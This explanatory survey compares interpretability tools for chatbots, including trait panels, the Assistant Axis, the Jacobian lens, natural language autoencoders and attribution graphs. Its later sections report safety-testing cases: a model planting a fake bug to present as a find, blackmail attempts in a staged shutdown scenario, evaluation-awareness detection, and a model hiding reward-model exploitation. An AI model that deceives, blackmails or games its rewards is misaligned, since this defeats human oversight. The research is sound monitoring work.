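In the researchers' tests, $N$ was 8. They made the change in ten neighbouring layers at the last token and repeated it for each new token until the answer was complete. A bar pinned at 100% therefore shows a setting the user chose. It also uses a different direction, at a different position, from the ordinary readings.

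To test the controls, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, under opposite settings, and GPT-4 judged which answer went with which setting. With the control probes, GPT-4 was right 93 to 100% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is strong evidence that the directions affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because the test added a large vector to ten layers and ordinary conversations don't involve that.

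One example shows why a user might want these controls. Asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it said there were no direct flights. A reader would take that for a fact about airlines and have no reason to connect it with a guess about their income. The panel at least shows the user the guess and lets them see the answer without it. In the team's own study, 19 people tried the panel.

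### From contrasting prompts to a trait score

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn have built two panels for the System Model. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes the first, which is for people designing their own chatbots. The designer writes a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation, and the panel predicts eight of the chatbot's traits before anyone has talked to it: empathy, sociability, encouragement, humour, formality, sycophancy, hallucination and toxicity. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes the second, which updates after every message and covers six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romantic behaviour, sophistication and how robotic the chatbot is. The first panel uses Llama-3.2-3B and the second uses Llama-3.1-8B, both open models from Meta.

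Both follow the persona-vector recipe. For each trait, a Claude model writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts. For empathy, one pair contrasts compassion and careful listening with detachment and a focus on facts. Claude also writes 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama answers every question under all ten prompts, which gives 400 replies. GPT-4.1-mini rates the replies, and the researchers discard those that don't show the intended behaviour. They average the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply, average again over the replies on each side, and subtract one side's average from the other's. The result is a trait vector $v$ for each layer. This takes a few hundred replies per trait, whereas TalkTuner used thousands of conversations per attribute.

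The score comes from a single activation $a$, taken at the last token of the system prompt in the 2025 panel and at the last token of the user's latest message in the 2026 panel. The latter can reflect the whole conversation so far, and the panel can update before the reply appears. Karny and colleagues prefer this to having another model grade the text, because a model might favour pleasing the user over accuracy without producing a sentence that looks sycophantic. However, the direction used for the score was learned from activations during replies, so testing is needed to show whether it also works on the state before the reply.

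The two papers print different formulas:

$$s_{2025} = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad s_{2026} = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Suppose an activation is $a = (3, 1)$ and a trait vector is $v = (2, 0)$. Their dot product is 6, and the length of $v$ is 2. If the two groups of replies had been twice as far apart, $v$ would be $(4, 0)$, with a dot product of 12 and a length of 4.

| | $v = (2, 0)$ | $v = (4, 0)$ |
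|---|---|---|
| Divide by the length (2025) | 6 / 2 = 3 | 12 / 4 = 3 |
| Divide by the squared length (2026) | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 12 / 16 = 0.75 |

Dividing by the length gives how far the activation extends in the trait's direction, regardless of the gap between the two groups. Dividing by the squared length gives the same distance in units of that gap, so a score of 1.5 means one and a half times the difference between, say, the average toxic reply and the average respectful one. After giving its formula, the 2025 paper also mentions normalising the score by the vector's magnitude. If that means a second division, the two papers use the same calculation.

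### What the percentages refer to

The user sees the same result with either formula, because both panels rescale each trait's score afterwards. Suppose $v = (2, 0)$ and the highest-scoring activation found for the trait is $(6, 1)$, which scores 6 under the first formula and 3 under the second. The activation $(3, 1)$ scores 3 and 1.5, which is 50% of the maximum in both cases.

The endpoints of the scale matter much more. For the 2025 panel, Karny and colleagues had Claude write 50 system prompts per trait that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. They varied the length of these prompts because length affects the score. The panel divides positive scores by the highest result and negative scores by the size of the lowest. For the 2026 panel, they simulated whole conversations under extreme system prompts, shuffled the order of the user's messages ten times for each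 prompt, and took the highest and lowest scores from any turn. A reading of 60% toxic therefore means 60% of the most extreme score that a set of invented prompts produced in one model. A regulator who wanted to set a maximum reading would first need a scale that means the same thing in different models.

Both panels give each trait two opposite labels, so a score of −0.3 for empathy becomes 30% "unempathetic". This treats zero as the neutral point, but neither formula ensures that it is. If toxic replies averaged $(5, 0)$ and respectful ones $(3, 0)$, the trait vector would be $(2, 0)$, and the 2026 formula would give the two averages scores of 2.5 and 1.5. Both are positive, so a typical respectful state would count as toxic unless the rescaling moved the zero. The 2025 procedure wouldn't move it, because it only divides.

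To validate the scores in 2025, the researchers asked Claude for 25 new system prompts per trait, each expressing the trait at a stated level from 1 to 5. They fitted a straight line between the requested levels and the resulting scores, and measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. $R^2$ was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The researchers may have had poor examples of hallucination, because it is hard to produce on demand. The finished chart shows users the hallucination score in the same way as the empathy score, despite its weaker fit.

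The 2026 version did much better, with $R^2$ of at least 0.90 for all six traits. It used 100 prompts per trait, levels from 1 to 10, and 20 questions for each prompt. Three people also rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by 0.99 points on average. In both papers the researchers also used this regression to choose the layer (layer 20 in 2025, layer 11 in 2026), so the reported fit is probably a little too high. The regression also can't detect a misplaced zero, because it fits the line's height as well as its slope.

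A larger problem is that neither the regression nor the human ratings measure how toxic or empathetic the model's replies were. The regression shows that the score follows the level requested in the system prompt, and the raters judged those prompts too. Someone using the panel wants to know about the replies, especially when they depart from the instructions.

In 2026, Karny and colleagues also simulated conversations to see whether individual messages change the scores. With an ordinary assistant prompt, messages meant to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Messages meant to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The messages may have failed to make the model sycophantic, or the score may respond only weakly to sycophancy. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, and the difference is important for a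 panel meant to warn about sycophancy.

### Drawing the state and its history

Both panels show the scores as a sunburst, a circular chart with two rings. The inner ring groups the traits by colour: green for desirable, red for potentially harmful and grey for neutral. Each trait has a wedge in the outer ring, which extends further from the centre as the score rises. Opposites such as "toxic" and "respectful" mirror each other across the vertical axis, and hovering over a wedge shows a definition and a percentage. Karny and colleagues chose a circle because people give too much weight to the top item in a list, and because the outline gives an impression of the whole character at a glance.

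A wedge also widens as it extends, so its area grows faster than its score. If the outer ring starts 1 unit from the centre, a wedge 1 unit long covers an area proportional to $2^2 - 1^2 = 3$, and one 2 units long covers $3^2 - 1^2 = 8$. Doubling the score makes the area about 2.7 times as large. The colours reflect the designers' own judgement. The 2026 chart puts "romantic" in the red sector, although some people choose a companion chatbot for that quality.

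A sunburst shows one moment, so the 2026 version adds a *drift panel* below it. The user clicks a wedge to select a trait, and the panel follows that trait through the conversation. Each turn is a dot placed between the trait's two opposite labels, and a line joins the dots. Clicking a dot restores the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the message that preceded it. The user can therefore trace a change to a message, though not to a word, which partly makes up for the panel being separate from the text.

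Several traits may move at once while the user is reading the reply, so the user can easily miss a change. After each turn, the software finds the trait that has moved most and draws attention to it. The drift panel switches to that trait, a line with "Behavioral Swing" and the trait's name appears under the user's message, and the message, the dot and the wedge all pulse gently. Someone who writes that they have been feeling lonely might see the romantic score rise and connect the rise to their message.

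The cues catch jumps much better than slow drift. Suppose sycophancy rises by 0.05 on each of ten turns while another trait moves by 0.1 each time. Sycophancy rises by 0.5 in total, half the distance from zero to the top of its scale, without appearing in any cue. Karny and colleagues, who tested the panel with 246 people, acknowledge that comparing only the latest two turns is a limitation and suggest describing changes over the whole conversation. Until the panel does this, users can notice a trait's gradual rise only if they already suspect it and select that trait.

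### A single dimension beside the chat

A panel can be simpler still. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) describes a direction in activation space linked to the helpful character that chatbots adopt by default. Steering a model towards the Assistant end reinforces helpful and harmless behaviour, and steering it away makes the model more likely to identify itself as something else. Some users push a model away deliberately, but it can also drift during ordinary conversation. Lu and colleagues report that movement along this direction predicts when a model will slip into harmful or bizarre out-of-character behaviour.

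Anthropic, the company behind Claude, worked with Neuronpedia to build a demonstration that shows this measurement during a chat. The demonstration, Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), presents two copies of Llama 3.3 70B side by side, with a scale running from "Role-Play" to "Assistant". One copy is the ordinary model. The other uses *activation capping*, which limits how far its activations can move from the Assistant end. Visitors can open prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, or start their own. The second copy lets them see how limiting the measured quantity changes the replies, which a gauge alone would not show. After the first replies differ, though, the two conversations have different histories, which may also contribute to later differences.

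A single scale is easy to watch and leaves little doubt about which reading matters. Karny and colleagues object that it can't support a judgement across several traits. A chatbot playing a harmless wizard and one encouraging a lonely user's dependence could both score far from the Assistant end. The scale would show that each had left its usual character, but not which character it had taken on.

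## The case for translating internal states into words

A summary panel can show only the traits its designers chose in advance, and its percentages mean little to readers who don't know the scale. A readout made of words avoids both problems. Readers already know what "dangerous" means, and a method that can return any word in the model's vocabulary may return one that nobody thought to look for.

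*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which a user tells a Claude model that they took some Tylenol and their pain is gone. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens at the word "is", before the model had begun to reply. For a standard dose of 1,000 mg, the top words included "safe" and "maximum". For a dangerous 8,000 mg, they included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the lens gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. A panel of gauges would have shown the difference between the doses only if one of the gauges measured drug safety.

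A lens uses fixed arithmetic to produce a list of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to write several sentences about one activation. Sentences can express much more than a list of words, but they can also include claims the activation doesn't support.

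### Correcting for the layers a lens skips

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using it on GPT. It decodes every layer as if it were the last, which is roughly right near the top of the network. Lower layers may represent a concept along a different direction from the one used later.

Suppose, as an invented case, that activations have only two numbers. The output table looks for "spider" in the first and "chair" in the second. A middle layer stores "spider" as $h = (0, 3)$, and the later layers, on average, exchange the two numbers. The Jacobian lens includes that exchange as its matrix $J$:

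$$h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens reads $h$ directly and returns "chair". The Jacobian lens reads $Jh$ and returns "spider".

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this problem representational drift and reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. To address it, the paper introduces the tuned lens, which adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction.

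That training goal can hide the steps a reader wants to see. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt that the model completes with "red" after identifying the reference to Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "valea" lower down. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. In the earliest layers, its advantage over the logit lens came from a constant that it adds regardless of the input.

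The team also built six sets of prompts with known hidden steps. The Jacobian lens found those steps more reliably than the other two methods on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. Through most of the network, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, so users who treat its top word as that prediction will often be wrong.

### Replacing "spider" with "ant"

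Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens returns it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If $V$ holds the lens directions for the two words side by side, the edit is

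$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, works out how much of each direction the activation contains. If the two directions were simply the first two axes and the activation were $(5, 1, 3)$, then $c$ would be $(5, 1)$ and the edited activation $(1, 5, 3)$. Everything outside the two directions stays the same. After this edit at every token, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

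Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", the edit could have been changing the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at various depths. Swaps of the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model first works out the animal and then how many legs it has.

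Swaps worked less often in a test of countries, months, animals and number words across sixteen question templates, where only 76 of 192 succeeded. Most failures came where the lens had shown the original concept weakly, and number words did badly. A word the lens shows strongly is therefore better evidence than one it shows weakly.

Zahedi and colleagues' independent tests on Gemma, a small open model, support the lens for facts about places but not for antonyms or translation. Gurnee and colleagues had reported a success with an antonym in a large model. They asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and when they swapped the English directions for "big" and "long", the Chinese answer changed from "big" to "long". The results may differ because of the size of the models, or because Gurnee and colleagues chose a single example while Zahedi and colleagues tested systematically. Others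 can investigate this with the code the original team has released, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* takes readers through a small example on an open model.

### Decoded words beside a chat

Neuronpedia hosts a public demonstration of the Jacobian lens on open models. It shows the chat on one side and, on the other, decoded words for the whole conversation and for each token. Gurnee and colleagues used a more detailed viewer in their own work. It shows the prompt above a table of the top word for every token and layer. When the user pins a word, a heatmap shows how highly it ranks in every cell. One prompt asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, while the lens showed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness".

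An overall list requires a rule for combining the cells. For example, the researchers counted how often each word reached the top ten while Sonnet 4.5 narrated its stream of consciousness. "Thinking" did so in 58% of cells and "feeling" in 17%. Such a count favours words that persist, so a warning that appears on only one token could drop out of the list.

The best argument for putting decoded words next to the tokens they come from is that a single token can matter a great deal. In one coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, then inserted a fake one that it planned to present as a discovery. The lens decoded "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

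In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The lens gave "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised that the scenario was staged. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Removing the directions for words about fakery and testing changed what it did. In another 180 runs, it attempted blackmail 13 times and wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%.

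In the same case, the list just before the model's reply also included "murder" and "assassination". A reader who saw only those words could easily expect something much worse than the refusals that followed.

### What a list of words leaves out

The basic lens splits "prompt injection" into "prompt" and "injection", so the reader has to recognise that they belong together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret the top words in some places, and they don't know whether those words are noise or content they failed to recognise.

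A more serious gap is that the lens can miss what the model does by routine. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage.

A word can also appear in the lens without affecting how the model does its task. While the model worked on a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Hugo, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for review, but they don't claim it would catch every harmful plan. Misbehaviour might become as routine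 for a model as breaking lines, and the lens might then miss it.

### From an activation to a paragraph and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description, $z$. The *activation reconstructor*, which keeps only the lower layers, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to reduce the average squared error $L$, and report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

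$$L = \text{average of } \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 1 and the reconstructor's error were 0.3, the score would be 0.7. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error, with more reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

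Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the summaries, they asked Opus to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where a text breaks off. They admit that this request "deliberately leads the witness" and adds unknown biases. Descriptions that read like accounts of the model's thoughts do so partly because of this request.

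Anthropic reports that the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. The team tested this on information that the activation should contain, such as facts about the user. Scores rose on all five tests, though some rose only slightly. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test went from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model with the original text would probably do well on all of these tests. The results therefore show that the descriptions carry information, but not that reading them is better than reading the text.

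### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The reconstruction score rates the description as a whole, and nothing in the training checks individual sentences. For one text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. A false detail like this can still raise the score, because naming a Korean chronicle steers the reconstructor towards Korean history.

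Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Removing true claims damaged reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, those related to the text's subject mattered more than unrelated ones. These are averages over noisy results, so the reconstructor can't be used to reliably identify the false sentences in a particular description.

The training record is stronger evidence against treating good reconstruction as proof that a description is accurate. As reconstruction improved, the verbalizer's rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat, and the researchers call that rate substantial. The verbalizer got broad themes right more often than names or quotations, so the researchers read its descriptions for themes and give little weight to single details.

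When the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Reconstruction therefore depends mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words, even when some of the sentences are false. If the two networks had instead been relying on a private code, even the themes would mean little.

All these checks concern claims about the input text, which a reader can verify by reading it. The method is attractive for its claims about the model, such as that it suspects it is being tested, but no text can confirm those. A description may also be wrong about the text and right about the model. For example, one that wrongly says a chronicle appears in the text could be correctly reporting that the model associates the passage with that chronicle. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation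 doesn't contain, whereas a lens only multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix.

Editing the description gives some evidence about the model itself. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match, reconstructed activations from both descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme about a mouse or a house, though some of the new lines were odd. This supports the claim that the model had planned the rabbit rhyme. The experiment does not support other parts of the description, which quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

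### Descriptions in safety testing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka, but the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. These examples confirmed the hypothesis without relying on the descriptions.

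It is harder to confirm that a model suspects a test when its text doesn't mention one. For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions of the model's internal state at 50 random tokens of its output and had another model flag any that referred to an evaluation. They marked a transcript if at least one description was flagged. They marked more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions they marked two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Noqta, a secondary source, gives rates of about 16% for a test involving destructive code, 26% for a coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude.

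These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description is enough. If each description had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the rule would wrongly mark

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

of transcripts. The low rates on ordinary use therefore suggest that false alarms are rare. But sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise every figure, so a rate of 20% doesn't measure how strongly the model believes anything. The researchers themselves recommend using the rates only for comparisons. The rates did move in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and they stayed level or fell when the team rewrote prompts to look more realistic.

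The method can also miss things that the model states openly in its text. In the blackmail test, it found suspicion less often than the model wrote about it. Random sampling explains part of this gap, because the statement takes up only a few tokens of a long answer. But even the descriptions of tokens near the statement did not mention the suspicion.

In a harder exercise, an automated investigator had to explain the behaviour of a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in how AI answers are scored, and to hide that it was doing so. Noqta reports that the investigator succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and under 3% without them. The choice of layer also mattered, as an autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but never their common cause.

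### A different description each time

The Jacobian lens always returns the same list for the same activation. The verbalizer picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so a second request about the same activation produces a different description. If it mentioned a test in 30% of its descriptions of some activation, a user who read one description would miss the mention 70% of the time. A user who read five would still miss it about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$).

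Fraser-Taliente and colleagues averaged over five descriptions when they built one of their edits. When reading descriptions, they look for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which they found were more often true. This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat the same mistake.

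Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take 500,000 tokens. The researchers consider full coverage impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. A lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual output step, so it can put words beside every token of a live chat. An interface for full descriptions has to let the user choose a few tokens and, ideally, request several descriptions of each. Neuronpedia hosts a page where people can generate descriptions for open models.

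Slava Chalnev, working independently, arrived at a very similar pair of networks at about the same time. His work makes it less likely that the design depends on something peculiar to Anthropic's models. To decide which sentences to believe, a user still needs a test outside the description, such as the change from "vodka" to "champagne".

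## The case for showing the computation as a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. Some features track the rough size of the sum, while others track that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95. An attribution overlay would probably shade "36" and "59", as any reader could guess. Decoded words might include "95" without showing how the model reached it. Asking the model doesn't reveal these routes either, because Claude says it carried the one, as in school, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

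Supporters of graphs argue that many steps contribute to an output, so a score on a word or a gauge leaves out the explanation. They say specialists should be able to see which step led to which, and then test the links. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives a medical example. Haiku received a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and suggested asking next about visual disturbances. It could have got there through a superficial association or through a diagnosis, and a list of active features wouldn't show which. The connections between the features indicated that it had used a diagnosis. When researchers intervened on that diagnosis, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of its alternative diagnosis.

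### Reading upwards from the prompt

An *attribution graph* explains one output token. The prompt runs along the bottom and the predicted token sits at the top. The active features are between them, each above the token where it was active and at the height of its layer. Lines called edges join the features, and each edge's weight estimates how much one feature contributed to the next. A feature that is active on two tokens appears twice, because it may contribute to different things in each place.

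Anthropic's researchers built the first of these graphs for their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. Its interface has four panes. The first shows the whole graph. When the user clicks on a node, the second pane lists the nodes that contribute most to it and those that receive most from it. The third shows the texts that activate it most strongly. The user pins important nodes to the fourth pane to build a smaller, labelled graph. Neuronpedia runs the tool in a browser for two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-4B, so users don't have to write any code.

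### Building a readable copy of the model

An SAE describes the state of a network at one point, but a graph has to describe steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a *cross-layer transcoder*, a related network that looks at what enters the model's feed-forward steps and predicts what comes out:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

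Here $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. The prediction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ adds up contributions from features at layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers, so one feature can affect many layers directly.

Using a cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the shorter one hides this. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful to the model.

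Replacing the feed-forward steps with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't raise the figure.

A copy that disagrees with the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one at every layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models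 compute the answer in the same way.

### What an edge measures

With those parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how much of the source's output reaches the target, either directly or through attention, and points in the direction to which the target responds. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

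Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from three nodes (the numbers here are invented). A "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and weight 0.5, so it contributes 2.0. A "state" feature has strength 2 and weight 0.3, so it contributes 0.6. The remaining 0.4 comes from an *error node*, which stands for the part of the model's computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The total is 3.0, of which "Dallas" supplies 67% and the error node 13%. These shares are exact for the local replacement model but are a hypothesis about the original model.

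Error nodes have edges leading out but none leading in, so a reader can't trace a path back past one. Sometimes they make up much of the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals, the model refused. Almost every node above the scrambled text was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the origin of the refusal, but the graph did show them where their explanation stopped.

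### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the software ignores the signs of the edges and converts the inputs to each node into shares that add up to 1. The influence along a path is the product of its shares. If "Texas" supplies half the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 60% of the input to the output token, that path gives "Texas" an influence of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. With the shares in a matrix $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

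$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The table shows the effect on one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes.

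| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many of the remaining nodes do nearly the same job. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merge the three features into one *supernode*. They do this by hand, using whichever similarity matters for the question, because no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

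Grouping by hand gives the researcher some freedom to influence the explanation. To limit this, Anthropic's team chose labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. Others are trying to automate the work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variants of a prompt that keep its structure but change the things it mentions. *ADAG* (2026) sorts features into 64 clusters according to what influences them and what they influence, then generates a description of each cluster.

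### From Dallas to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of the prompts, which Zahedi and colleagues later used to test the Jacobian lens, was the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku might have memorised "Austin" as the continuation or worked out the state first.

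The graph showed two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the longer one, "Dallas" features contributed to "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". In the shorter one, "Dallas" features promoted "Austin" directly. Shading the word "Dallas" couldn't have distinguished the two routes, because both start from that word.

The researchers then tested the groups in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. To find features for another state, they made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

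Hanna and colleagues repeated this with circuit-tracer on Gemma-2-2B, using a public transcoder with 2.5 million features. They made graphs for the Dallas and Oakland prompts, labelled the features by hand, and found groups of them for Texas and California. At the "Dallas" token, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%. "Sacramento", which had not been among the five most likely words, became the most likely, at 30.3%.

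This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. In the lens experiment on a different Gemma model, "Texas" also mattered at the city's token. But the edits are large. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, and they suspect that their interventions only partly capture the mechanism. The test therefore shows that the "Texas" step can control the answer, but not how much of the original 44.1% depended on it.

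Some of the apparent confirmation of the graph is also guaranteed, because the method calculates direct effects within the edited layers using the same fixed weights that produced the edges. The informative results come after those layers, especially in the model's answer.

Graphs can also direct attention to a token that readers might not think to inspect. In the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. An overlay might have marked that line break, but there is no visible word there to shade. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests this finding on open models, reports that in the original experiment, inserting a different planned word changed the line's ending in 70% of 25 poems. It also notes that the original paper doesn't give the numerical strength of the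 edits, so other researchers can't repeat them exactly.

### An earlier graph of attention heads

A graph doesn't require a trained dictionary of features. In *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), the nodes are the model's own activations at each token after every attention and feed-forward step. The user chooses a prediction, and the software works backwards from it, keeping only the connections that contributed more than a set threshold. The resulting graph shows the route information took from the prompt to the output.

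Clicking on a connection between two tokens shows which attention head was mainly responsible. The tool displays the head's attention weights, which always add up to 1, beside a map of its actual contributions, which add up to the head's importance at that step. The two can differ because a head can attend strongly to a token and still contribute almost nothing. Clicking on a feed-forward step lists the neurons that contributed most, and clicking on an activation shows its logit-lens words and the words that the latest step promoted or suppressed. In one example, a small model completes the end date of a war that began in 1732, and the tool shows that the feed-forward step in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32.

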